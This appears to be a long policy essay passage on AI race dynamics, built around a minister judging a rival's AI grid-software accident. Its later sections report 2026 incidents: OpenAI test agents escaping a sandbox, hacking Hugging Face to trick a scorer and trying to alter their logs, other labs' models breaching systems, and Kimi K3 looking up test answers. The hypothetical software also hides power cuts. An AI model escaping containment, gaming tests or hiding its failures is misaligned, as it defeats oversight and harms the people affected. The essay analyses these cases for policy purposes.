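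The disagreement over nuclear weapons depends largely on what counts as success, since states have limited the spread of the bomb but the great powers have kept thousands of warheads. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Leaders may build a weapon because they see the world in national terms, or they may decide to build it for other reasons and then use national terms to justify it. Sears's explanation holds only if the first is true. If the second is true, the minister would face a different problem, because a better description of the accident would not change the decision.

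### What nuclear weapons show about early warnings

In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), Matthew Rendall builds on Sears and asks how states come to adopt a technology that could destroy them and why they then can't get rid of it. Rendall, who also co-wrote *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, summarizes his answer in the forum post *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*.

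People disagreed at first about whether nuclear weapons threatened humanity's existence. Leading scientists and many politicians called for international control, and some wanted a world government. President Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognized the danger, states had built their defences around the bomb, which made it hard to give up. Rendall calls this a Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows how dangerous it is.

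Early accidents might offer a way out of the dilemma by revealing the danger, but they are likely to be small or ambiguous and will persuade fewer people. The grid failure is more convincing partly because three countries already relied on the software to run their electricity supply. Replacing the software could take years, and the engineers who know the old methods may have left. The accidents that would most clearly justify restraint may therefore happen after restraint has become difficult.

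Rendall's second explanation is that nuclear weapons appear to make major wars rarer but far more destructive if they happen. He expects deterrence to fail eventually, but perhaps not soon. Each generation can therefore enjoy most of the benefits while leaving much of the risk to later generations and other countries. A government might make a similar choice about AI if each year of faster progress brought it income and military strength while the yearly risk of catastrophe looked small.

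He borrows Yudkowsky and Soares's image of AI companies climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the last, except the top one, which explodes and kills everyone. Nobody knows where the top is. The climbers would learn from a survivable accident that the ladder is dangerous, but not how many safe rungs were left.

This part of his argument doesn't require the two states to hate or distrust each other. The leaders might be on good terms and still give more weight to the benefits they will enjoy in office than to a disaster that will probably come later. If so, the minister can't rely on reassurance alone, even in an assurance game.

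AI may differ importantly from nuclear weapons in how long the danger lasts. Nuclear danger lasts as long as the weapons do, but many people think superintelligence will stop being dangerous once developers have aligned it. Rendall is sceptical, because alignment may be a long and untidy process and any solution may not last. He claims only that his account may apply to AI. He has a stronger analogy in climate engineering, where a government might come to depend on spraying sulphates into the atmosphere, and temperatures might rise suddenly if it stopped.

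### Who promotes the story of a race

Sears expected powerful domestic groups to influence which account of a danger governments accept. Technology companies are among the most powerful of these groups for AI in the United States. *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), an unpublished paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, describes the companies' role. The Transformer article about the race narrative draws on this paper.

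The story of an AI race with China took hold in 2017, when China announced that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030. According to a report in the New Yorker, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that year that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. He was testifying about Facebook's handling of personal data after the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

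Military suppliers also benefited. Executives at Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China, and both companies won large defence contracts, including one worth $249 million for Scale in 2022. The Defense Department's annual budget request for AI more than doubled, from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

Companies used the same argument against regulation. In 2024, California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to safety-test their most powerful models before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz financed a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and connected it to every proposal, including one to relax copyright limits on training data. In August 2025, OpenAI's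 Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz helped launch a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that might help China overtake the United States.

Samm Sacks of the think tank New America described what she called an open secret in Washington to Transformer: "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments give up safety rules to gain speed, expecting to win first and fix the problems later. He adds that politicians benefit too, because a contest with a foreign enemy makes a simple story.

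The story of a race also seems to describe China poorly. China's main AI blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It focuses on spreading AI through industry and easing the problems of an ageing population. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will explore ways of developing general AI. Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power in one project, which an all-out effort would probably require. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story has been constructed and promoted almost entirely by people associated with the United States.

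That conclusion needs some caution. Public plans don't show what a government does in secret, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Transformer also has an interest in the matter. It discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which once gave OpenAI $30 million and paid for some of the policy research behind American controls on chip exports to China.

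Security concerns, and not only business interests, appear to drive the race. Transformer grants that some of its advocates sincerely believe in it and have legitimate concerns, and Abiri accepts that AI poses real problems for national security. President Biden's advisers worried that the first country to reach AGI might gain lasting dominance, and they imposed chip controls that Nvidia and other companies have resisted. It is hard to explain why the government would restrict sales by one of the industry's most valuable companies if the industry had simply dictated the policy.

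Abiri challenges the policy on its own terms. He argues that it makes no sense to abandon lasting safety rules for a lead that disappears so quickly. The measured gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months, according to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, though such gaps change with every new model. His objection is weaker against Aschenbrenner, who also wanted to stop China from copying American work. It applies mainly to a minister who speeds up AI development without protecting her secrets.

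Companies that agree America should win the AI race often disagree about how. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips from China, while Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. The minister could therefore use the national account of an accident to justify a crash programme to build superintelligence, tighter export controls, or a campaign to replace the rival's grid software with her own country's. The last two would not necessarily make any AI system more dangerous.

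Promoters of the race would have an advantage in the first days after an accident because they have lobbyists, advertisements and draft laws ready, and can explain what the accident means before investigators know what happened. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares AI with cases in which groups that had privileged information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. AI companies would be in that position, since few outsiders could judge whether the companies' own systems had the flaw that caused the accident. An independent investigation that examined software from several countries would reduce the promoters' advantage if it reported quickly.

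The story can weaken support for restraint on the other side too. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the American plan came out, which opens with the declaration that the United States is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. In Washington, conservatives criticized Senator Bernie Sanders in 2026 for appearing with two Chinese scientists at a discussion of international regulation. If a Chinese accident made such meetings look disloyal, the minister would lose some of the people who could tell her what the rival's officials really thought.

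### Whether the public would rally

Voters might push the government towards the national account even without encouragement from companies. Support for a leader often rises for a while after an international shock, which political scientists call the rally effect. In "Presidential Popularity from Truman to Johnson" (1970), John Mueller required a rallying event to be international, to involve the United States and particularly its president directly, and to be specific, dramatic and sharply focused. He included dramatic technological news, such as the launch of Sputnik.

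The grid failure meets only some of these criteria. It is international and its death toll is dramatic. But the victims live on another continent, the software belongs to a foreign company, and the minister's head of government is not directly involved. The event is also not sharply focused, because for four days it looks like a series of unrelated faults. A rally would be much more likely if the software had cut power to hospitals in the minister's own country, or if people at first believed that the rival had done it deliberately. Her head of government could also become directly involved by giving the rival a televised ultimatum.

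After the attacks of September 11, 2001, George W. Bush's approval in Gallup's polls rose from 51 to 90 percent within two weeks, and it took about two years to fall back to 51. That is the largest rally Gallup has recorded for a president, and an accident abroad would be unlikely to produce a similar one.

Amélie Godefroidt's *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes* (2023) combines 325 studies covering more than 400,000 participants. She finds that terrorism is associated with more hostility towards outsiders, more conservative attitudes and more support for leaders, but only under certain conditions. The minister shouldn't assume that a software failure will rally the public, since even terrorism doesn't reliably do so and many people would judge an accident less harshly than an attack intended to kill.

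Rachel Myrick's *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021) tested a related belief, that a foreign enemy brings Americans together. She analysed speeches in Congress and opinion polls, and ran a survey experiment that drew participants' attention to a security threat from China. She found little evidence that such threats reduce hostility between the parties. How people respond depends largely on existing political divisions at home.

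Her results suggest that a Chinese AI accident could become another issue that divides Americans. One party might blame the administration for leaving the country dependent on foreign software, and the other might blame regulation for holding back an American alternative. Both could still call China a threat, so a divided public would not necessarily favour restraint. But the president would find it harder to claim that the whole nation supported a crash programme.

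### From support for a leader to support for faster AI

Even a large rally in support for a leader would not by itself speed up AI, because the leader still has to decide how to use that popularity. John F. Kennedy's approval rose during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and within a year he had agreed with the Soviet Union on a direct line between the two governments and a partial ban on nuclear tests. A popular leader may be better able to make an agreement with a rival, since opponents will find it harder to call the agreement a sign of weakness.

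For a rally to favour racing, the public also has to conclude from the rival's failure that their own country needs more AI. People who have just watched an AI system cut off power to hospitals may not draw that conclusion. Many Americans disliked AI before the incidents of 2026, and a voter may be angry with China and also want fewer data centres nearby. Supporters of a race try to link the two issues. The head of the American Edge Project, a group that Meta has funded, claims that Chinese propaganda is meant to persuade Americans to stop building data centres. After a Chinese accident, such a claim might embarrass local opponents of data centres, or it might sound absurd.

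People can also fear something without asking the government to do much about it. Rendall cites surveys in which many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a considerable chance of killing them, but few named it among their country's most important problems. Howard Schuman and his colleagues gave two explanations in 1986. People saw the threat as a distant worry, while unemployment and inflation were already affecting them, and they felt they could do nothing about nuclear war.

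A deadly accident would make the danger of AI seem much closer, at least for a time, but it might not make people feel more able to reduce it. Racing has an advantage because a government can start at once and show the public new buildings and larger budgets. Joint restraint depends on a foreign government, and its success would mostly consist of things that didn't happen. If the minister wants public support for her second memorandum, she probably needs to offer something equally concrete, such as a date for talks or a list of the installations that inspectors would visit.

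How soon a government acts could matter more than the size of the rally. Public attention may fade within months, but a government that signs contracts for power stations and computing centres in the first weeks will still have those facilities years later, along with the companies and workers who depend on them. A brief burst of anger could therefore have lasting effects even if most voters later regretted it, which would be a smaller-scale version of Rendall's lock-in.

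A survey experiment could test whether anger makes people favour faster AI development. Researchers would give everyone the same report of the grid failure but randomly vary whether the software came from China, an American company or an unnamed developer. They would then ask separately about approval of the president, hostility towards China, faster AI development and a treaty. If blaming China raised only approval of the president and hostility towards China, it would be misleading to call the result support for a race. Researchers would also need to ask about a treaty in which China had already agreed to inspections, because someone who opposes restraint by one side alone might accept it from both.

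## What an accident reveals about the actor that caused it

Voters may blame the rival within hours, but the minister can't tell from their anger whether the rival deserves it. The memorandum for speed makes three factual claims: the rival's conduct caused the grid failure (premise 1), the rival will be as careless again (premise 2), and the minister's own side is materially safer (premise 3). The accident is evidence for these claims, but it is often weaker than it seems in the first week.

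### How far one accident should move an opinion

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how much a new fact should change a belief. It compares how likely the fact would be if the belief were true with how likely it would be if the belief were false. Suppose the minister gives even odds that the rival's developers are reckless rather than careful. She thinks reckless developers have a 30 percent chance of a serious accident in a given year, and careful ones 20 percent, because the technology is hard for anyone to control. After the accident, the probability that they are reckless is

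0.5 × 0.30 / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 0.60.

Her suspicion should rise only from 50 to 60 percent. If careful developers had a 3 percent chance of an accident, her suspicion should rise to 91 percent. These figures and those in the calculations below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

The two results differ only because of how often careful developers have accidents, and one accident is little evidence of that rate. Investigators can use decades of aviation records to estimate how often a well-run airline loses an aircraft, but no such records exist for advanced AI.

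The minister's earlier opinion matters too. With the 30 and 20 percent figures, an adviser who was 80 percent sure that the rival was reckless should now be 86 percent sure, and one who was 20 percent sure should now be 27 percent sure. They still disagree widely about whether the rival is reckless, even though both have reasoned correctly from the same accident.

### Careless rival or dangerous technology

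The minister needs to know more than whether the rival is reckless, because premise 3 is about her own companies. Suppose she is choosing between two explanations that she thinks are equally likely.

| Explanation | Chance of an accident at the rival | Chance of an accident on our side |
|---|---|---|
| The technology is hazardous for everyone | 30% | 30% |
| The rival is careless | 30% | 5% |

The rival's accident was equally likely under both explanations, so it does not change the odds. An accident at one of her own companies would be six times as likely if everyone were at risk, so it would raise the probability of the first explanation to 86 percent. A year without an accident at home would lower that probability only to 42 percent. Five such years would lower it to 18 percent if the systems stayed much the same, but AI systems change too much for that assumption to hold.

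The minister can therefore learn more about premise 3 from a small failure at home than from a large one abroad. But her companies have good reasons not to tell her about these small failures, especially while they are asking her for money.

The comparison leaves out a third possibility, that both sides are fairly safe and the rival was unlucky. If each side's risk in that case is 5 percent and all three explanations start out equally likely, the rival's accident makes the third much less likely and the other two more likely. The minister should then raise her estimate of the rival's annual risk from about 22 to 28 percent, and of her own side's from about 13 to 17 percent.

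So she should become more worried about her own companies too, though only half as much as about the rival. In the earlier example from Tan's model, the proportion would have to reach 89 percent to make her more cautious. Half is well short of that, so her saviour premium would still grow. The comparison is loose, because a grid accident is not an AGI catastrophe, but it shows that she can accept the argument for getting there first without reasoning badly, provided she has a sound basis for the 5 percent.

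### Why the leader and the more open side can look worse

Counting accidents is a poor way to compare actors that do different amounts of dangerous work. Suppose one developer has one serious incident per 100,000 tests of its most capable systems and another has three. If the first runs a million tests and the second runs 100,000, the first will have ten incidents and the second three, even though the first is three times as careful. The leader also works with stronger systems, which can escape situations that would have stopped a weaker one.

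Eric Xu's remark that Chinese AI may be too far behind to face these risks fits this pattern, but the difference in exposure may not last. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke writes that China has nearly 1,000 large language models and that its industry is putting far more resources into agents, AI systems that act with little supervision. She expects Chinese systems to behave in worrying ways eventually. If she is right, a Chinese accident in 2027 might mainly be evidence that Chinese companies had caught up.

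Some careful practices also increase a developer's own risk of an accident. A developer that tests whether its models can break into computers has to let them try, and it may switch off some of their safeguards to see the worst they can do. A developer that never runs such tests avoids accidents during testing, but its customers may have the accident later.

Disclosure distorts the comparison in a similar way. A rival might be either careless and secretive, with a 30 percent chance of an accident and a 20 percent chance of admitting one, or careful and open, with a 10 percent chance of an accident and a 90 percent chance of admitting it. The minister has a 6 percent chance of hearing about an accident in the first case and a 9 percent chance in the second. If she initially considers the two cases equally likely, news of an accident should lower her belief that the rival is careless from 50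 to 40 percent.

That result holds only for accidents that a company or government could hide. Nobody could have hidden eleven thousand deaths in three foreign countries for long. The minister can mostly ignore this distortion when she considers the grid failure, but she should remember it when an adviser compares countries by their number of smaller incidents.

### How people explain a rival's failure

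People don't usually work through probabilities when they judge an opponent's mistakes. In 1979 the psychologist Thomas Pettigrew proposed that people tend to blame an outsider's bad behaviour on character but excuse the same behaviour in their own group as the result of circumstances. He called this the ultimate attribution error. He drew partly on a 1974 experiment in which Donald Taylor and Vaishna Jaggi asked Hindus in southern India to imagine a Hindu or a Muslim treating them well or badly. The participants tended to attribute a Hindu's kindness to character and a Hindu's unkindness to circumstances, and they did roughly the reverse for Muslims.

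Later work supported only part of this theory. Miles Hewstone reviewed the experiments in 1990 and found that people often favour their own group in such explanations, but not everywhere or in every respect. In his study with Colleen Ward in Malaysia and Singapore, Malay participants showed the bias, but Chinese participants in Malaysia did not. None of these experiments involved governments or technical accidents. Still, a cabinet that has regarded a country as an enemy for years seems at least as likely to make this mistake as a student in a laboratory, and the mistake would lead it to accept premises 1 and 3.

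Research on industrial safety comes closer to the minister's situation. In a 2006 chapter on learning from accidents, Richard Cook and David Woods described a pattern they called "distancing through differencing". People who hear about an accident elsewhere look for differences between that place and their own, and conclude that they have nothing to learn from it. Cook and Woods studied a factory that had a chemical fire during maintenance. People there knew about an earlier, similar fire at one of the company's plants abroad, but had decided it wasn't relevant, partly because they considered the foreign workers less skilled and less careful.

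This kind of reasoning is so persuasive because there are always some real differences. The minister's engineers can truthfully say that their grid software uses a different model, different training data and different safety rules. But they would also have to show that one of those differences would have prevented the power cuts or stopped the software from hiding them.

### What Soviet officials made of Three Mile Island

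In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, letting cooling water escape from a reactor. The operators misread their instruments and reduced the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. For the Soviet Union, this was a rival's accident with a technology both countries were building as fast as they could.

In *Midnight in Chernobyl* (2019), Adam Higginbotham describes how Soviet officials blamed the Three Mile Island accident on the failings of capitalism. A senior scientist wrote that the accident had no bearing on the Soviet industry, claiming that it had better-trained operators and higher safety standards. In 1983, Boris Semenov, a Soviet official at the International Atomic Energy Agency, wrote in the agency's bulletin that a serious loss of coolant was "practically impossible" in the RBMK, one of the main Soviet reactor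 types. He based this on a real difference in design, which was that the RBMK divided its coolant among more than a thousand separate channels. An RBMK at Chernobyl exploded in 1986.

The reaction in private was more sensible. Higginbotham writes that Soviet physicists began to study how severe accidents might happen and revised the safety rules, but that the responsible ministries did not make the RBMK reactors comply. A foreign government that relied on the public statements would therefore have underestimated how much Soviet experts had learned. Seeing the new rules would have led it to overestimate how much safer the reactors had become.

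In 1975 an RBMK reactor near Leningrad showed some of the same instability that later destroyed the reactor at Chernobyl, then suffered fuel damage and released radioactivity. Soviet authorities kept the accident secret, even from the operators of other RBMKs. An American presidential commission, by contrast, published a long and unflattering report on Three Mile Island within seven months of the accident there. Anyone who compared the public records in 1980 would have thought the Americans had the more dangerous industry.

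Sonja Schmid's *Producing Power* (2015), a history of the Soviet nuclear industry before Chernobyl, argues against the view that Soviet engineers were reckless by nature. It explains the choice of reactors and the division of responsibility for them by the problems planners and engineers were trying to solve, and many of their decisions looked reasonable at the time. The case is a limited guide to AI. A thorough study of the stuck valve at Three Mile Island would not have revealed the RBMK's particular flaws, and historians pay attention to Soviet complacency in 1979 because of the Chernobyl accident in 1986. But Soviet officials did treat a rival's accident as confirmation that their own side was safer, and they were badly wrong.

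### The record of 2026

The best-documented AI accident so far happened at OpenAI. In July 2026 the company was testing how well several unreleased and recent models could attack computer systems, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. The tests were supposed to run in isolation, but the agents got onto the internet, used a shared file service as a message board, and broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and expected many other models, including freely available ones, to be as capable soon.

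OpenAI let three outside investigators work at its offices for six days. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research examined how the agents behaved and why in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce answers to the test. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. Many press accounts had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. Some agents also tried to alter the logs of what they had done.

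The agents gained nothing from their days of trying to deceive the scorer, because OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had found its answer. Most of the trouble came from the hardest problems. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Commentators disagreed about what had failed. Kenneth Rogoff, a Harvard economist writing in The Korea Times, blamed human error and hubris, and compared the incident with the unproven theory that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. He thought the models had not cheated from their own point of view, because they had broken no explicit rule. But in reasoning extracts that OpenAI published, one agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" before continuing. Common Dreams reported that Heidy Khlaaf of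 the AI Now Institute objected to the word "rogue". In her view, the models were doing a task that people had set them, with tools that people had given them, and had learned from a faulty reward system. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute stressed that nobody had misused the models and that "the AI itself was the attacker".

Khlaaf and Rogoff's explanations favour premise 1 because they attribute the accident to the developer's decisions. But the explanation also has to fit the other companies. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had broken into real systems during testing. Three Anthropic models had got into three organizations' systems during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations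 during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that laboratories can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside a test environment, and that researchers don't expect better security alone to solve the problem.

For an official in Washington, these are accidents on her own side. In the earlier comparison, one such accident raised the probability that the technology is hazardous for everyone from 50 to 86 percent, and a second, independent one would raise it to 97 percent. The American accidents are not fully independent, because the companies use similar methods, hire from the same small group of people and compete with one another. American haste may therefore be to blame, but that would support premise 3 no better than the technology being hazardous for everyone.

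### Kimi K3

An official in Washington who wanted a Chinese accident to point to could find one in August, in OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026). The incident happened during a test that an American firm, Frontier Security, ran with free software from the UK's AI Security Institute (Insurance Journal, 2026). Neither the institute nor Moonshot, the Chinese company that developed the model, ran the test, although the title suggests that a Chinese company's model had overcome a British government institute's defences.

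A configuration error in the firm's test environment left an internet connection open. Kimi K3 found the connection, looked up the published solution to its task and used that instead of solving the problem, according to The Next Web (2026). It didn't break into anyone's systems. The researchers thought other models with the same access would probably do the same, according to The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment, researchers say*.

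Premise 1 fails here. The model was Chinese, but the immediate mistake was American, and the behaviour was common enough that the researchers expected it from other models. They had a better case against Moonshot for letting anyone download the model without the protections they thought it needed against misuse for hacking. Once a company has released a model that way, it can't watch how people use it or take it back. The release was a decision about safety, and the minister could fairly hold it against Moonshot even if the escape had never happened.

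### Are American developers safer than Chinese ones?

Ratings of company practice are more direct evidence on premise 3 than a list of accidents. In the most recent broad comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The scores for December 2025 come from the previous edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025).

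| Company | Owner's country | Overall score, December 2025 | Overall score, July 2026 | Grade for existential safety, July 2026 | Grade for current harms, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.67 | 2.66 | D+ | B- |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.31 | 2.28 | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.08 | 2.01 | D | C |
| Meta | United States | 1.10 | 1.32 | F | D- |
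| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | 1.12 | 0.88 | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.98 | 0.87 | F | C- |
| xAI | United States | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | not rated | 0.33 | F | F |

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, so an American official has some support for premise 3. The gap also grew slightly, from 0.83 to 1.04, though the institute had added two indicators and a new reviewer. But the American companies differ from one another by as much as two points. Z.ai and Alibaba both scored higher than xAI, and both did better on current harms than xAI or Meta. Whether premise 3 holds therefore depends heavily on which American company wins the race.

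Existential safety is the area closest to the minister's concern, because it covers plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. The best grade there was a D+. The leaders are ahead of their Chinese competitors, but she can't tell from the gap between a D+ and an F whether the chance of a catastrophe differs by ten percentage points or a tenth of one. The Future of Life Institute calls inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one". It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to stop on their own if their systems became too dangerous.

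The grades are based mainly on what companies publish. The institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it can't check whether companies' claims are true. It sent every company a survey, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral didn't answer. Answering was one of the 37 indicators, so a secretive company would lose points even if its laboratories were well run. The reviewers received an explanation of Chinese regulation, under which companies may deal with the authorities rather than publish their own policies, but they still concluded that the Chinese ratings mostly reflected those rules rather than the companies' own initiative.

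The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, about five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had just ranked first for risk assessment because it tested its models more broadly than its competitors and worked with more outside testers. Its accident then happened during a test of this kind. A developer that tests more has more opportunities for such an accident, so the accident doesn't make the grade wrong, but a good score for published practice didn't prevent it. The reviewers had also told OpenAI to assess the risks of using models internally before it used them widely. That advice came closer to addressing the weakness that mattered in July.

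Chinese companies have been publishing more about safety since then. According to Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, one analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and 15 September 2026 found that only 3.6 percent came with a safety report from the developer. But in the autumn, Tencent released an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside tests of severe risks, and DeepSeek paid another organization to assess whether one of its models could escape human control. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to the model in the August test. Thorbecke doesn't show that the test caused the change, and a few reports don't show that the companies now act on what they find. Still, the rival appears to be learning something, and premise 2 assumes that it won't.

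Some Chinese safety work is easy to miss from abroad. CAICT, a research institute under the Chinese government, invited companies to register for a new round of safety evaluations in 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. But according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China*, its publisher Concordia AI, a Beijing-based group that tests models independently, found in the first quarter of 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving across the field while safety against loss of control was stagnating.

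A state's safety advantage depends on its government as well as its companies, because a government in a race may take over the most important decisions. Aschenbrenner assumed that the US government would use its lead to make superintelligence safe, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would be aligned. Premise 3 could therefore be true of Anthropic without being true of the United States.

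### What real recklessness would look like

The minister can learn more from how the developer behaved before and after the accident than from the accident itself. In the first calculation, the grid failure raised the probability of recklessness to 60 percent. Suppose investigators now find that the developer had concealed an earlier failure from its customers, which half of all reckless developers would do but only 5 percent of careful ones. The probability rises to 94 percent. If the developer had instead published a full account within days, which 80 percent of careful developers would do but only 20 percent of reckless ones, the probability would fall to 27 percent, lower than before the accident.

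She has to be clear about who concealed what. The grid software hid the power cuts for four days, which is evidence about the system and perhaps about the whole technology, but not yet about the honesty of the people who built it. To judge their honesty, she can look at what they did on the fifth day and what their government did when the hospitals asked for an explanation.

Ignored warnings are harder to interpret. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed that an agent was using the message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. According to Axios, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to the message board but decided not to stop the evaluation. In early July, a security team repaired the shared file service after the agents' activity had overloaded it, and the tests resumed. The May observation never reached the leaders handling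 that repair, who didn't realize that the message board existed or what it meant. Forlini notes that OpenAI learned of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face only about a week after it happened.

All this looks worse to someone who knows how it ended. In experiments from 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and told different groups that it had ended in different ways. People who were told a particular ending rated it as more likely from the start than people who weren't. To judge the staff who kept the test running in June fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts they saw and how many were harmless.

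On the public evidence, OpenAI was negligent. Its monitoring was poor, its teams didn't share what they knew, and its training had sometimes rewarded the kind of behaviour involved in the accident. There is no sign that a manager understood the danger and carried on to meet a deadline, which would be much stronger evidence of recklessness. But OpenAI limited the outside investigation to events between 7 and 13 July, and the most important warnings came in May and June, for which the public has only the company's own account.

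A commenter on the forum version of the investigators' report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, complained that OpenAI had set extremely restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wanted AI companies to give outsiders the access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour. If American investigators couldn't get all of this from an American company, the minister should not expect to get it soon from a hostile state.

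She could learn more by having her engineers test her own companies' grid software in a simulation of the same cold spell, to see whether it cuts power to hospitals and hides the cuts. Suppose the software would fail this test 60 percent of the time if the problem were common to the technology, but only 5 percent of the time if the rival had simply been careless. If she started at even odds, a failure would make her 92 percent confident that the problem was common, while a pass would make her 70 percent confident that the rival was to blame, which is more than the accident alone could justify. The simulation might take a few weeks, and she could order it before signing either memorandum.

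## Whether a responsible winner would reduce the danger

Even if the minister's own grid software passes its test and the investigators confirm that the rival was careless, she still doesn't know whether winning would make anyone safer. For that, her side would have to stop the rival from building a dangerous system later, or protect people from that system (premise 5). It would also have to stay careful while it hurried (premise 6).

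### Could the winner stop the rival?

The usual argument for premise 5 relies on the claim that AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. As *Against racing to AGI* explains, people who expect this reason that the owner could run huge numbers of copies of the AGI, which would do most kinds of work and speed up research, including AI research. The owner would then turn its economic and technological superiority into military power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes a more specific fear, that AI could find a rival's nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers or create an impenetrable missile defence. The rival could then no longer deter an attack by threatening to retaliate.

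The value of a lead depends on how fast technology is advancing. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom the same paper quotes, think AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade unless countries agree to slow down. At that rate, a seven-month lead would equal almost six years of progress at today's pace. That would greatly help a state in a conventional war, but it might not be enough to disarm a nuclear power. For a seven-month lead to be worth thirty years, progress would have to be about fifty times as fast as it is now.

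The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the same collection as Kreps and colleagues, argues that such an advantage is unlikely. To escape nuclear retaliation, the winner would first need to destroy the rival's weapons before anyone could fire them. It would have to find submarines, trucks, bombers and hidden stores and hit them all at about the same time, without ever having rehearsed the attack under real conditions. If the rival has 100 separately hidden weapons and the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the attacker has only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. The rival can lower that chance further with decoys.

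Fearon thinks the alternative, a near-perfect defence, would be even harder. The rival could use missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle small nuclear bombs into the winner's cities in advance. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger opponent. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet the United States has failed to make it give up its nuclear weapons. If the rival's leaders believed that losing their AI programme meant losing power, they would probably accept a high risk of nuclear war to keep it.

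Fearon admits he has no answer if an AI could brainwash or blackmail the officers who control nuclear weapons, though he considers such powers fanciful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. This is fair, but it doesn't help the case for racing much. As Fearon points out, if AI could bring godlike powers, nobody could safely trust even their own government with them.

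Fearon's argument mainly concerns invasion and coercion. It does not rule out a narrower version of premise 5, because closing a laboratory requires less than conquering a country. A winner might use cyberattacks to ruin the rival's largest training runs without attacking its nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that a one-sided ability to break into an enemy's military systems could matter a great deal for a while. But the winner would have to keep attacking for as long as the rival kept attempting such runs, and hope that the rival never treated the attacks as an act of war.

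### Protecting people from a careless latecomer

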